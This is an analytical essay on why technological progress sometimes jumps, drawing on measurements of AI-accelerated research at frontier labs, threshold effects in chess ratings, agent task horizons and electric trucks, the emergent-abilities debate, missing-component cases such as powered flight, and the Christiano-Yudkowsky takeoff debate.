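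Hyejin Youn and colleagues (2015) examined US patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a combinatorial process*. They found that inventors had come to rely mainly on combining existing technologies and seldom introduced entirely new ones. This supports Weitzman's premise, but finding a critical stock would also require knowing what share of untried combinations would work.

### Feedback in research

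Success in research can lead to more success in at least two ways. First, a striking result attracts people and money, which produce more success. Buzzard described the second half of this loop when he said that more people would bring the change sooner.

AI companies' revenue has followed this pattern. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. More revenue pays for more *compute*, the processing power that companies use to train and run models.

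Part of the rise in these figures, which resembles runaway feedback, comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows 10-fold. Although neither company speeds up, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year.

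The second loop runs through tools. For instance, engineers use computers to design better computers. Yet chips have not improved at an ever faster rate, because the remaining problems got harder as the tools got better. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up Moore's law had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

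Whether AI research would accelerate itself depends on the balance between these two effects. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability multiplies the effective research effort by a, and that the next doubling then requires b times as much effort. Each doubling takes b/a times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next three go as follows:

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
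|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 1.2 | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| a = 1.2, b = 1.2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| a = 1.2, b = 1.5 | 12 months | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 |

AI research accelerates itself if a is greater than b. In the top row, an infinite number of doublings would take only 60 months in total. That is impossible, so some other limit would have to slow progress within five years. The ratio a/b has a critical value of 1, like the multiplication factor in a reactor, but below 1 progress slows down instead of stopping.

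The test is whether progress speeds up with a fixed amount of compute. If it speeds up only because companies buy more chips, the cause is the financial feedback loop, which depends on how many chips manufacturers can make and investors will pay for.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort makes AI better. The first two stages determine *a*, and the third determines *b*. In the second stage, extra labour adds little to the total effort if researchers have to wait for experiments that need scarce compute, because labour cannot replace compute.

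AI can therefore speed up research without making research accelerate itself. Self-acceleration means that the pace keeps rising. If AI tools doubled the pace of research once and then had no further effect, the slope of progress would change only once.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first detailed measurements of this loop come from late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 staff members. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*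 quotes the main findings at length.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Staff said that AI contributed mostly by assisting human researchers and less by working fully autonomously.

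Employees' estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Doing a fixed set of tasks 12 times as fast means saving eleven-twelfths of the time, which leaves very little time for any remaining work. Even if each person's tasks go that fast, the company may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

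Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached an intermediate figure from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was 8 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a typical researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

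METR's main estimate has several weaknesses. It covers tasks that a computer can grade, and Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may have been slower. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase. Part of that period came before the first reasoning models, and in April Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics and attributed it to those models. Finally, outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

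The internal data helped distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Zvi notes that the public models alone would fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate, so an outside observer in October 2026 could reasonably have called the change a jump. With the unreleased models included, the whole line is steeper.

People with better access also found the acceleration hard to foresee or recognise. METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold at the time, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

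### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, and its figures show why activity is a poor measure of progress. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that by mid-August, coding agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time had been below total human time. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but they had more compute as well. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

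A second report in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), showed that agents were becoming more capable but were still much better at some tasks than others. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing software to run models for users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

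The increase in results was much smaller. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's rate of progress since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year on its own version of the capabilities index. That is 17% above the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while agents' working time per researcher had grown 11-fold. The two rates come from different versions of the index and different periods, so 17% is only a rough estimate, but it is far below an 11-fold increase.

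The same Russian report describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate also rests on opinion, but staff had to weigh agents against something else they value, and the resulting estimate is far below 12. Staff also attributed most of the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models to people.

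In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its report on the model Gemini 4 Argon drew on a survey of 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests, according to another Russian news report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of the changes. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

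This is weaker evidence against acceleration than it may seem. The later rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, which matches the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. Over six months, the difference adds up to only 0.16 points, less than two months' progress at the earlier rate, so DeepMind's data are compatible with either no acceleration or a modest one.

Google's executives have made stronger claims about the same period. In the week of the report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* reports that on 30 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, attributed faster development to advances in self-improvement. Brin's statement is consistent with the October report, since AI can help with research without measurably speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu's stronger claim,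 that development has sped up, would need newer measurements to support it.

### Has AI research passed the critical value?

There is now a fairly strong case that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but a weaker one that the research is accelerating itself. Davidson thought METR's findings made the first stage of the loop look much stronger, since a moderate improvement in AI had led to a large increase in research labour. They also counted against the view that a lack of compute would prevent any large speed-up, because the pace had already doubled. But compute could still become the bottleneck later. METR expected no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident.

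In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters rely too much on tests with clear right answers. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than prominent forecasts implied. If this slower growth continues, *a* in the condition above will be lower than test scores suggest. However, Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

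Progress at fixed compute is also hard to measure, because some new algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but 4 times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A company that credited the whole fourfold gain to its researchers would overestimate what they could achieve without more compute. Davidson thinks the error is probably small, because companies seem to measure algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows less in that time. The companies have the data to check this, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

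## Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Steady progress can produce a sudden result when it crosses a threshold, even without feedback or a phase transition. This can happen, for example, when a machine overtakes a rival, when every step of a long task has to succeed, or when a new product becomes cheaper than an old one.

### Overtaking a rival

Chess players have ratings on the Elo scale, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If a program is rated D points above its opponent, its expected score is

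E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The program expects 10% when it is 382 points behind and 90% when it is 382 points ahead, so it has to gain about 763 points to go from one to the other. At 50 points a year this takes about 15 years. At 400 points a year it takes less than two. The table follows two programs that both start 800 points behind the same human player, whose rating stays fixed:

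| Program's rating minus player's | Expected score | Years needed at 50 points a year | Years needed at 400 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| −400 | 9% | 8 | 1 |
| −200 | 24% | 12 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 2 |
| +200 | 76% | 20 | 2.5 |
| +400 | 91% | 24 | 3 |

Someone who watched only the slower program's match results would see it lose almost every time for eight years, even though its rating rose by the same amount each year. The ratings of real chess programs rose nearly as steadily, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

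Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, described several cases of this kind in the essay *Horses* (2025). Steam engines improved steadily for about two centuries while people kept using horses, and then most of the working horses in the United States disappeared within a few decades. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, and grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers to losing 90%. Jones wrote that this reversal took ten years, but at 50 points a year it would take 15.

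The essay's last example is Jones's own job. Jones and other long-serving staff used to answer about 4,000 technical questions a month from new colleagues. Six months after Anthropic's model Claude became good enough to answer some of these questions, they were getting 80% fewer. This is one person's account of a single task, which was easy to hand over because a new colleague loses little by asking Claude first.

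People's abilities vary, so machines overtake them more gradually. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues for this reason that "competing with humans" is not a single threshold, and adds that a machine's lead or deficit also differs from task to task. A chess program level with a 1,200-rated club player must gain 1,600 points to match a 2,800-rated world champion. That takes 32 years at 50 points a year, but only four at 400. How suddenly a machine overtakes people therefore depends on how fast it improves compared with how widely people differ.

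### Tasks with many steps

One wrong step can spoil a long calculation, a computer program or a mathematical proof. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then all n steps succeed with probability p^n.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
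| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Raising the success rate per step by 4.9 percentage points, from 95% to 99.9%, cuts errors by a factor of 50. If engineers halve the error rate every year, starting from 5%, success on the 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 8%, 28%, 53%, 73% and 86% over five years. The 500-step task follows roughly the same path 2.3 years later.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and compared their success with the time people needed for the same tasks. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. For the best agents, this horizon was doubling about every seven months.

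In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then 2^(−t/T), where T is the 50% horizon, so T works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't produce two days' work just by doing it twice.

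The model also shows how a steady trend can lead to a sudden result. If a task is eight times as long as the agent's horizon, the agent succeeds 0.4% of the time. As the horizon keeps doubling, success rises to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. At seven months per doubling, the rise from 6% to 71% takes 21 months.

Users who need more reliability have to wait longer. According to the model, an agent succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks about a seventh as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% of the time only on tasks a seventieth as long. It reaches 99% on a given task about four years after it reaches 50%. Two companies that need different levels of reliability could therefore give the same work to the same series of agents and first find them useful several years apart.

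Later evidence has made the high-reliability figures much less certain. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies a factor of about three. Ord withdrew the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because under a more flexible curve every model's failure rate seemed to fall as the task went on. The curve's parameter k, which is 1 for a constant rate and lower for a falling one, was about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people.

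The change has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect at 99%. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of 52 seconds, while a k of 0.6 gives about three seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the flexible one but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

Even the falling failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its average success is 72% on 10-minute tasks and 29% on 80-minute tasks. A single half-life that gave 72% at 10 minutes would give only 7% at 80, so the failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant for each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proved that the usual curves cannot rule out such a mixture, or even a failure rate that rises within each task.

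Zhao cites a finding that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs of the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This suggests that agents either can or cannot do a particular task, more often than their average success rates would imply. Using the older version of METR's data, and assumptions that cannot be checked against it, Zhao concluded that the failure rate of five leading models did not fall steadily as a task went on. With the newer version, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the times humans take to do the tasks.

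*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length directly, in 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by roughly the same proportion with each added step, as the simple formula predicts. In the other eight, a threshold fitted the results better, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length.

Task length can also work like a chess rating. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests that a long task is hard mainly because it is more likely to contain one very hard step. In this model, an agent of strength a completes a task of length b with probability a/(a + b), which is equivalent to the Elo formula. Each doubling of the agent's strength is worth about 120 Elo points. If strength doubles every seven months, the agent's success rate on a given task would rise from 10% to 90% in 3.7 years, compared with 2.6 years under a constant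 half-life. Ord replied that the half-life was only a first approximation, and that a better model would probably include steps of varying difficulty.

### When a new product becomes cheaper

If two products do the same job, a small change in their relative cost can switch a buyer entirely from one to the other. Heavy electric trucks in China are a recent example. According to the International Energy Agency, electric trucks still cost two to three times as much to buy as diesel ones. But fleet operators care more about the total cost of buying and running a truck, and in China that cost is now lower for electric trucks, even heavy ones that cover 500 km a day.

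New-energy trucks, which are mostly battery-electric, made up 0.7% of heavy truck sales in China in 2021 and 12.9% in 2024, according to Semafor's *China's next EV boom* (2026). UA.News' *China's electric truck share reached 50.3% in September* gives 28.9% for 2025 and 38.1% for the first nine months of 2026. The government had been aiming for 40% by 2030.

The growth was steadier than it looks from these percentages. The ratio of new-energy trucks to other heavy trucks sold rose by a factor of about 2.8 a year from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, new-energy trucks would have had a 29% share in 2025, almost exactly the actual figure. This is only one test, and the method worked less well the next year, when the same rate would have given 53%.

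Under the Elo formula, a player who gains a fixed number of points a year multiplies their odds by a constant factor each year. The same pattern in the truck market may arise because buyers reach the break-even point at different times. UA.News reports an estimate that electric trucks are about 19% cheaper per tonne-kilometre under favourable conditions, but that the advantage shrinks if a truck covers few kilometres or has to carry less cargo because of its battery. An operator with long daily routes might switch several years before one whose trucks stand idle half the week.

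Policy also moved the break-even point. The government paid up to about $20,000 to owners who replaced old trucks, which the International Energy Agency says could cover 20–50% of the extra price of an electric one. Buyers hurried to use the subsidies in December 2025, and the new-energy share briefly reached 53.9% before falling to about 23% in March. It was back at 50.3% in September, partly because the market had shrunk by 21% in a year. If the market had not shrunk, the 33,100 new-energy trucks sold that month would have made up about 40% of it.

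A forecaster who followed only battery prices could thus have been wrong about the date by years. The World Resources Institute calculated that without any policies, zero-emission heavy trucks in China would not become competitive in regional delivery until the 2030–34 models. Diesel prices matter too. The University of Exeter's *Electric trucks closer to 'tipping point' than many realise* reports that electric trucks would reach cost parity five to seven years sooner if diesel stayed 30% more expensive.

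### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models started a long argument about whether sudden results are real. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted published test scores against training computation and gave eight examples from five families of models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then did far better. Another family, LaMDA, needed 68 billion.

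One of the examples shows how a threshold can mislead experts. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the design or training method might be at fault. PaLM, a later model with the same basic design, did better than chance at 540 billion parameters.

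Wei and colleagues called such a change a phase transition. They noted that scoring might be part of the explanation, since a test that requires an exact answer gives no credit for getting closer. On six of the tasks, the models' prediction error fell while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete, because some of the tasks only required choosing an option, where small errors can't add up over a long answer.

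Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that scoring explained nearly all of it. Their model uses the same arithmetic as a task with many steps. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets all five digits of a sum right with probability p^5:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
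|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column improves evenly, while the middle column seems to show a sudden new ability. A small test exaggerates the effect. For example, a model that is right 0.24% of the time has a 78% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became smooth. They then asked many more questions and found that even the smallest model got answers exactly right more often than chance.

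They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 main metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent. One was multiple choice, which gives full marks if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise. When they rescored LaMDA's answers by the probability it had given to the right option, its emergent abilities disappeared, which was a good answer to the point about multiple-choice tasks. Finally, they produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough metric.

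The result does not hold for every test. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored two large multiple-choice exams by probability and still found a turning point. Even on continuous metrics, performance stayed flat until the model's general prediction error fell to a certain level, and then it rose.

### The same training with two outcomes

Researchers had usually trained one model of each size, so they could not separate the effect of size from luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different *random seeds*, which set a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the results formed two groups, with some networks doing well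 and others failing almost completely.

As the networks grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success once more than half succeeded. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. A researcher who trains one network of each size may well see two failures and then two successes, and conclude that the ability first appears at the third size. Another researcher using different seeds might put the threshold at the second size or the fourth.

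The two groups remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. There was also a minimum size for the longer sums, since no network with fewer than three layers managed them. Some three-layer networks did, although most networks succeeded only at considerably larger sizes.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. Training a large model 80 times from scratch would cost too much, so the team took an existing model with 500 million parameters, reset part of it to random values and continued its training with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training text, some models scored near zero and the rest scored at least 25%, which is what guessing gives on a four-option exam. The main difference was that the higher-scoring models had learned to answer in the required format, a much smaller achievement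 than learning the subject. All of the models with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar randomness in complete training runs of small language models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Those that learned it did so abruptly and at different times, usually earlier in larger models. Each jump came just after the model learned which parts of the earlier text to use, a change that researchers can observe inside the network.

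The way answers were scored created much of the original evidence for emergence, especially in arithmetic, but some networks do acquire an ability in one step. These cases are small jumps rather than threshold effects. A forecaster can tell the two apart by scoring the same answers on a continuous metric and repeating the training with other random seeds.

### Is a threshold effect only an artefact?

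*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows steady improvement. That depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone studying how networks learn should use the finer metric. But an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct, and mathematicians don't accept a proof with one false step. For these purposes the all-or-nothing metric is the right one, and the sudden change it shows in what networks can do is real.

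A threshold is an artefact if nobody's decisions depend on it. For example, a researcher might set a pass mark of 70% on a test even though a model that scores 71% is no more useful than one that scores 69%. The threshold is real when a truck becomes slightly cheaper to run than its rival, because a fleet may then order hundreds.

One economic argument is that thresholds people care about should rarely cause sudden gains in value. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. If the best guns fire bullets at only 100, a manufacturer would spend nearly a hundred times as much as usual to pass the threshold early. Bullet speed would then jump, but the first such gun would be far more expensive as well as far better, so value for money would rise little at first.

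This argument assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is and can buy faster progress. It applies poorly to Word in Context, where GPT-3's developers did not know that a larger model would be enough. It also applies only to the first product to pass the threshold. Later ones may cost much less, and then buyers do see a large gain.

Users can also make a threshold less abrupt by checking the work along the way. In the earlier task of 100 steps with 95% reliability per step, someone who can check only the final result would need about 169 attempts on average. If they can check after every ten steps and repeat only the part that failed, the whole task takes about 1.7 times as much work on average as a perfect run. A program with 95% reliability may therefore already be useful to someone who can check every ten steps, while it is nearly worthless to someone who cannot check until the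 end.

### Predicting the date

Forecasters can often find a continuous metric to extrapolate. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project in which continuous metrics made the ranking or results on five well-known tests over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the final compute. But the method does not always work. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls it a challenge to predict how larger models will perform on particular tasks, even with carefully chosen metrics.

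The level at which the result changes is usually harder to find. The error in the predicted date is the error in this level divided by the rate of progress, so mistakes matter less when progress is fast. A forecaster who misjudges an opponent's strength by 200 Elo points will be wrong by four years if the program gains 50 points a year, but by six months if it gains 400. The twentyfold disagreement about agents' 99% horizons amounts to 4.3 doublings, or about two and a half years at seven months per doubling.

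Sometimes users can calculate the level in advance. Suppose a mathematician needs an hour to prove a lemma and 12 minutes to check a proof suggested by the program in the earlier example. The program saves time on average only if more than 12/60, or 20%, of its suggestions are right. If a proof assistant can check each suggestion in one minute, the required share falls to less than 2%, so a program that wasn't worth using before can become worth using without improving.

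## New methods and missing components

In the last example, adding a proof checker made a program useful when it had been nearly useless on its own. The same can happen in any technology whose parts only work together. People may improve most of the parts for years with little benefit because one necessary part, the *missing component*, isn't available. When somebody supplies it, all the earlier improvements become useful at once.

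### Output that depends on every part

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) described technologies of this kind in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The O-ring was a rubber seal, one of thousands of components in the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because the seal failed in cold weather. In Kremer's model, making something takes several tasks, and its value is proportional to the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. Good work on one task therefore cannot make up for very bad work on another. Kremer used the model to explain why skilled workers tend to work together, and why small differences in skill can lead to large differences in income between countries.

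The same multiplication works for the parts of a machine. Suppose that a machine has five parts and that each can be anywhere from useless (0%) to perfect (100%). Engineers steadily improve four of them for ten years, but make no progress on the fifth until year 11:

| | Each of the first four parts | Fifth part | Output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Year 5 | 70% | 5% | 1.2% |
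| Year 10 | 90% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Year 11 | 90% | 90% | 59% |

The first ten years add 3 percentage points and year 11 adds 56. But fixing the fifth part at the start would have added only about 5 points, so most of that gain depends on the earlier work.

A logarithmic scale makes the earlier work easier to see. Output grows about 10-fold in the first ten years and 18-fold in the eleventh. This is still a jump, equal to about 12 years of progress at the earlier rate.

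As the other four parts improve, fixing the fifth also becomes about ten times as valuable. This gives people who understand the machine a growing reason to look for the missing component, although those who see only its output may conclude that the field is failing and leave it.

### Powered flight

An aeroplane needs wings that can lift it, an engine light enough for the wings to carry, and a way for the pilot to control it. In the 1890s inventors made much more progress on the first two than on the third. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made about 2,000 glides and published tables of the lift that curved wings produce. But he steered by swinging his body, which gave him too little control in gusty wind, and he died after a crash in 1896. That year Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unmanned steam-powered model for more than a kilometre.

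Langley then spent about $70,000, most of it from the US War Department, on a machine that could carry a person. Its engine produced 52 horsepower, more than four times as much as the Wright brothers' engine would. The machine fell into the Potomac River on both of its launches in late 1903. The frame was too weak, and the pilot had no good way to stop one wing from dropping.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, started with the problem of control. In 1899 they used a kite to test a way of twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a small wind tunnel and tried up to 200 wing shapes. With their next glider, in 1902, they could turn and keep their balance, and they practised on it hundreds of times. They added an engine only after that, and their mechanic built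 it in about six weeks. The whole project cost them less than $1,000.

The Wright brothers' first powered flight, on 17 December 1903, lasted 12 seconds, and their longest that day lasted 59. Their flights reached five minutes in November 1904 and 39 minutes in October 1905, almost 200 times as long as the first.

Measured only by the length of controlled powered flights, aviation made no progress before December 1903 and then advanced very fast. The Wrights' gliding records, however, show progress from 1900 onwards. Aeroplanes became useful later, as the first one had no practical use and the US Army did not buy one until 1909.

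### Electric factories

Factory electrification took much longer. The economist Paul David (1990) used this example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Power stations had been selling electricity in New York and London since the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

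A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power from the shafts down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity kept the shafts and belts and replaced the engine with a motor, or with several motors that each drove a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and a repair could still stop a whole group.

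The larger savings came when each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could put up light single-storey buildings with windows in the roof and arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. But this often meant building a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still made money. Electricity also had to get cheaper, and engineers and architects had to learn to design factories around it.

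Productivity in American manufacturing grew about 5 percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that the spread of electric motors could account for about half the difference.

The missing component here was a new way to lay out a factory, which each owner had to adopt separately. One company's output might jump when it moved into a new building, but thousands of companies moved in different years, so their combined output began to grow faster rather than jumping.

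### A new method that starts out worse

A new method is often worse than the old one at first. The Wrights' first flight, into a strong wind, covered the ground at about 11 km/h, which is slower than a bicycle. The new method can still win if it improves faster. In this example, the old method improves by 5% a year, and the new one starts at a fifth of its level but improves by 40% a year:

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
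|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 110 | 122 | 134 | 148 |
| New method | 20 | 39 | 77 | 151 | 295 |

The new method overtakes the old one between years 5 and 6. People who always use the best available method get 5% more each year until then and 40% more each year afterwards, so their progress speeds up without a jump. Someone who followed both methods from the start could have predicted the crossover years ahead.

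Now suppose the inventors keep the new method secret until year 8. Performance then doubles the moment they reveal it, a jump equal to about 14 years of progress at the old rate. Whether a new method causes a jump can therefore depend on when people first see it and start to use it.

Investment can make the change sharper. A new method may get little of it while it is behind. Once it moves ahead, investors and engineers switch to it, and it improves even faster. This would not happen if they had foreseen that the new method would overtake the old one and had switched early. How often people do this in important fields is part of a long-running debate about AI.

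### Christiano's argument for small steps

People who expect AI to become far more capable than humans call the transition the *takeoff*. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that it would probably be gradual, meaning that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. The economy now takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's gradual takeoff includes four years of growth at about 19% a year.

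Christiano's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had long warned that AI might become superhuman very suddenly. In September 2021 the two argued for several days on a chat server, and other researchers joined in. The essayist Scott Alexander summarised both sides in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Although Christiano argued that progress would be more gradual, he told Alexander that he saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff.

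His argument has three premises:

1. When an ability would be valuable, people start working on it early and put a lot of effort into it.
2. It is usually easier to make a slightly worse version of something than a good one, so somebody makes the worse version first.
3. The worse version is already useful, so people notice it, pay for it and measure it.

If all three hold, each new system is only a little better than one that people already use. The metric they care about then rises in small steps, even if some steps involve clever new ideas. Someone would soon supply a missing component, because many people would see how much it was worth.

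### Do people look in the right place?

Yudkowsky agreed that people invest in things they know to be valuable, but he thought they often did not know where to look. In 1903 the world was spending heavily on transport, but hardly any of that money went to work like the Wright brothers'. Over a century later, companies were spending billions on software, but DeepMind had the only medium-sized team with large computing resources working on a program like AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A field can have a huge total budget and still leave most directions unexplored. Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret", which means an important fact that people could discover but few know.

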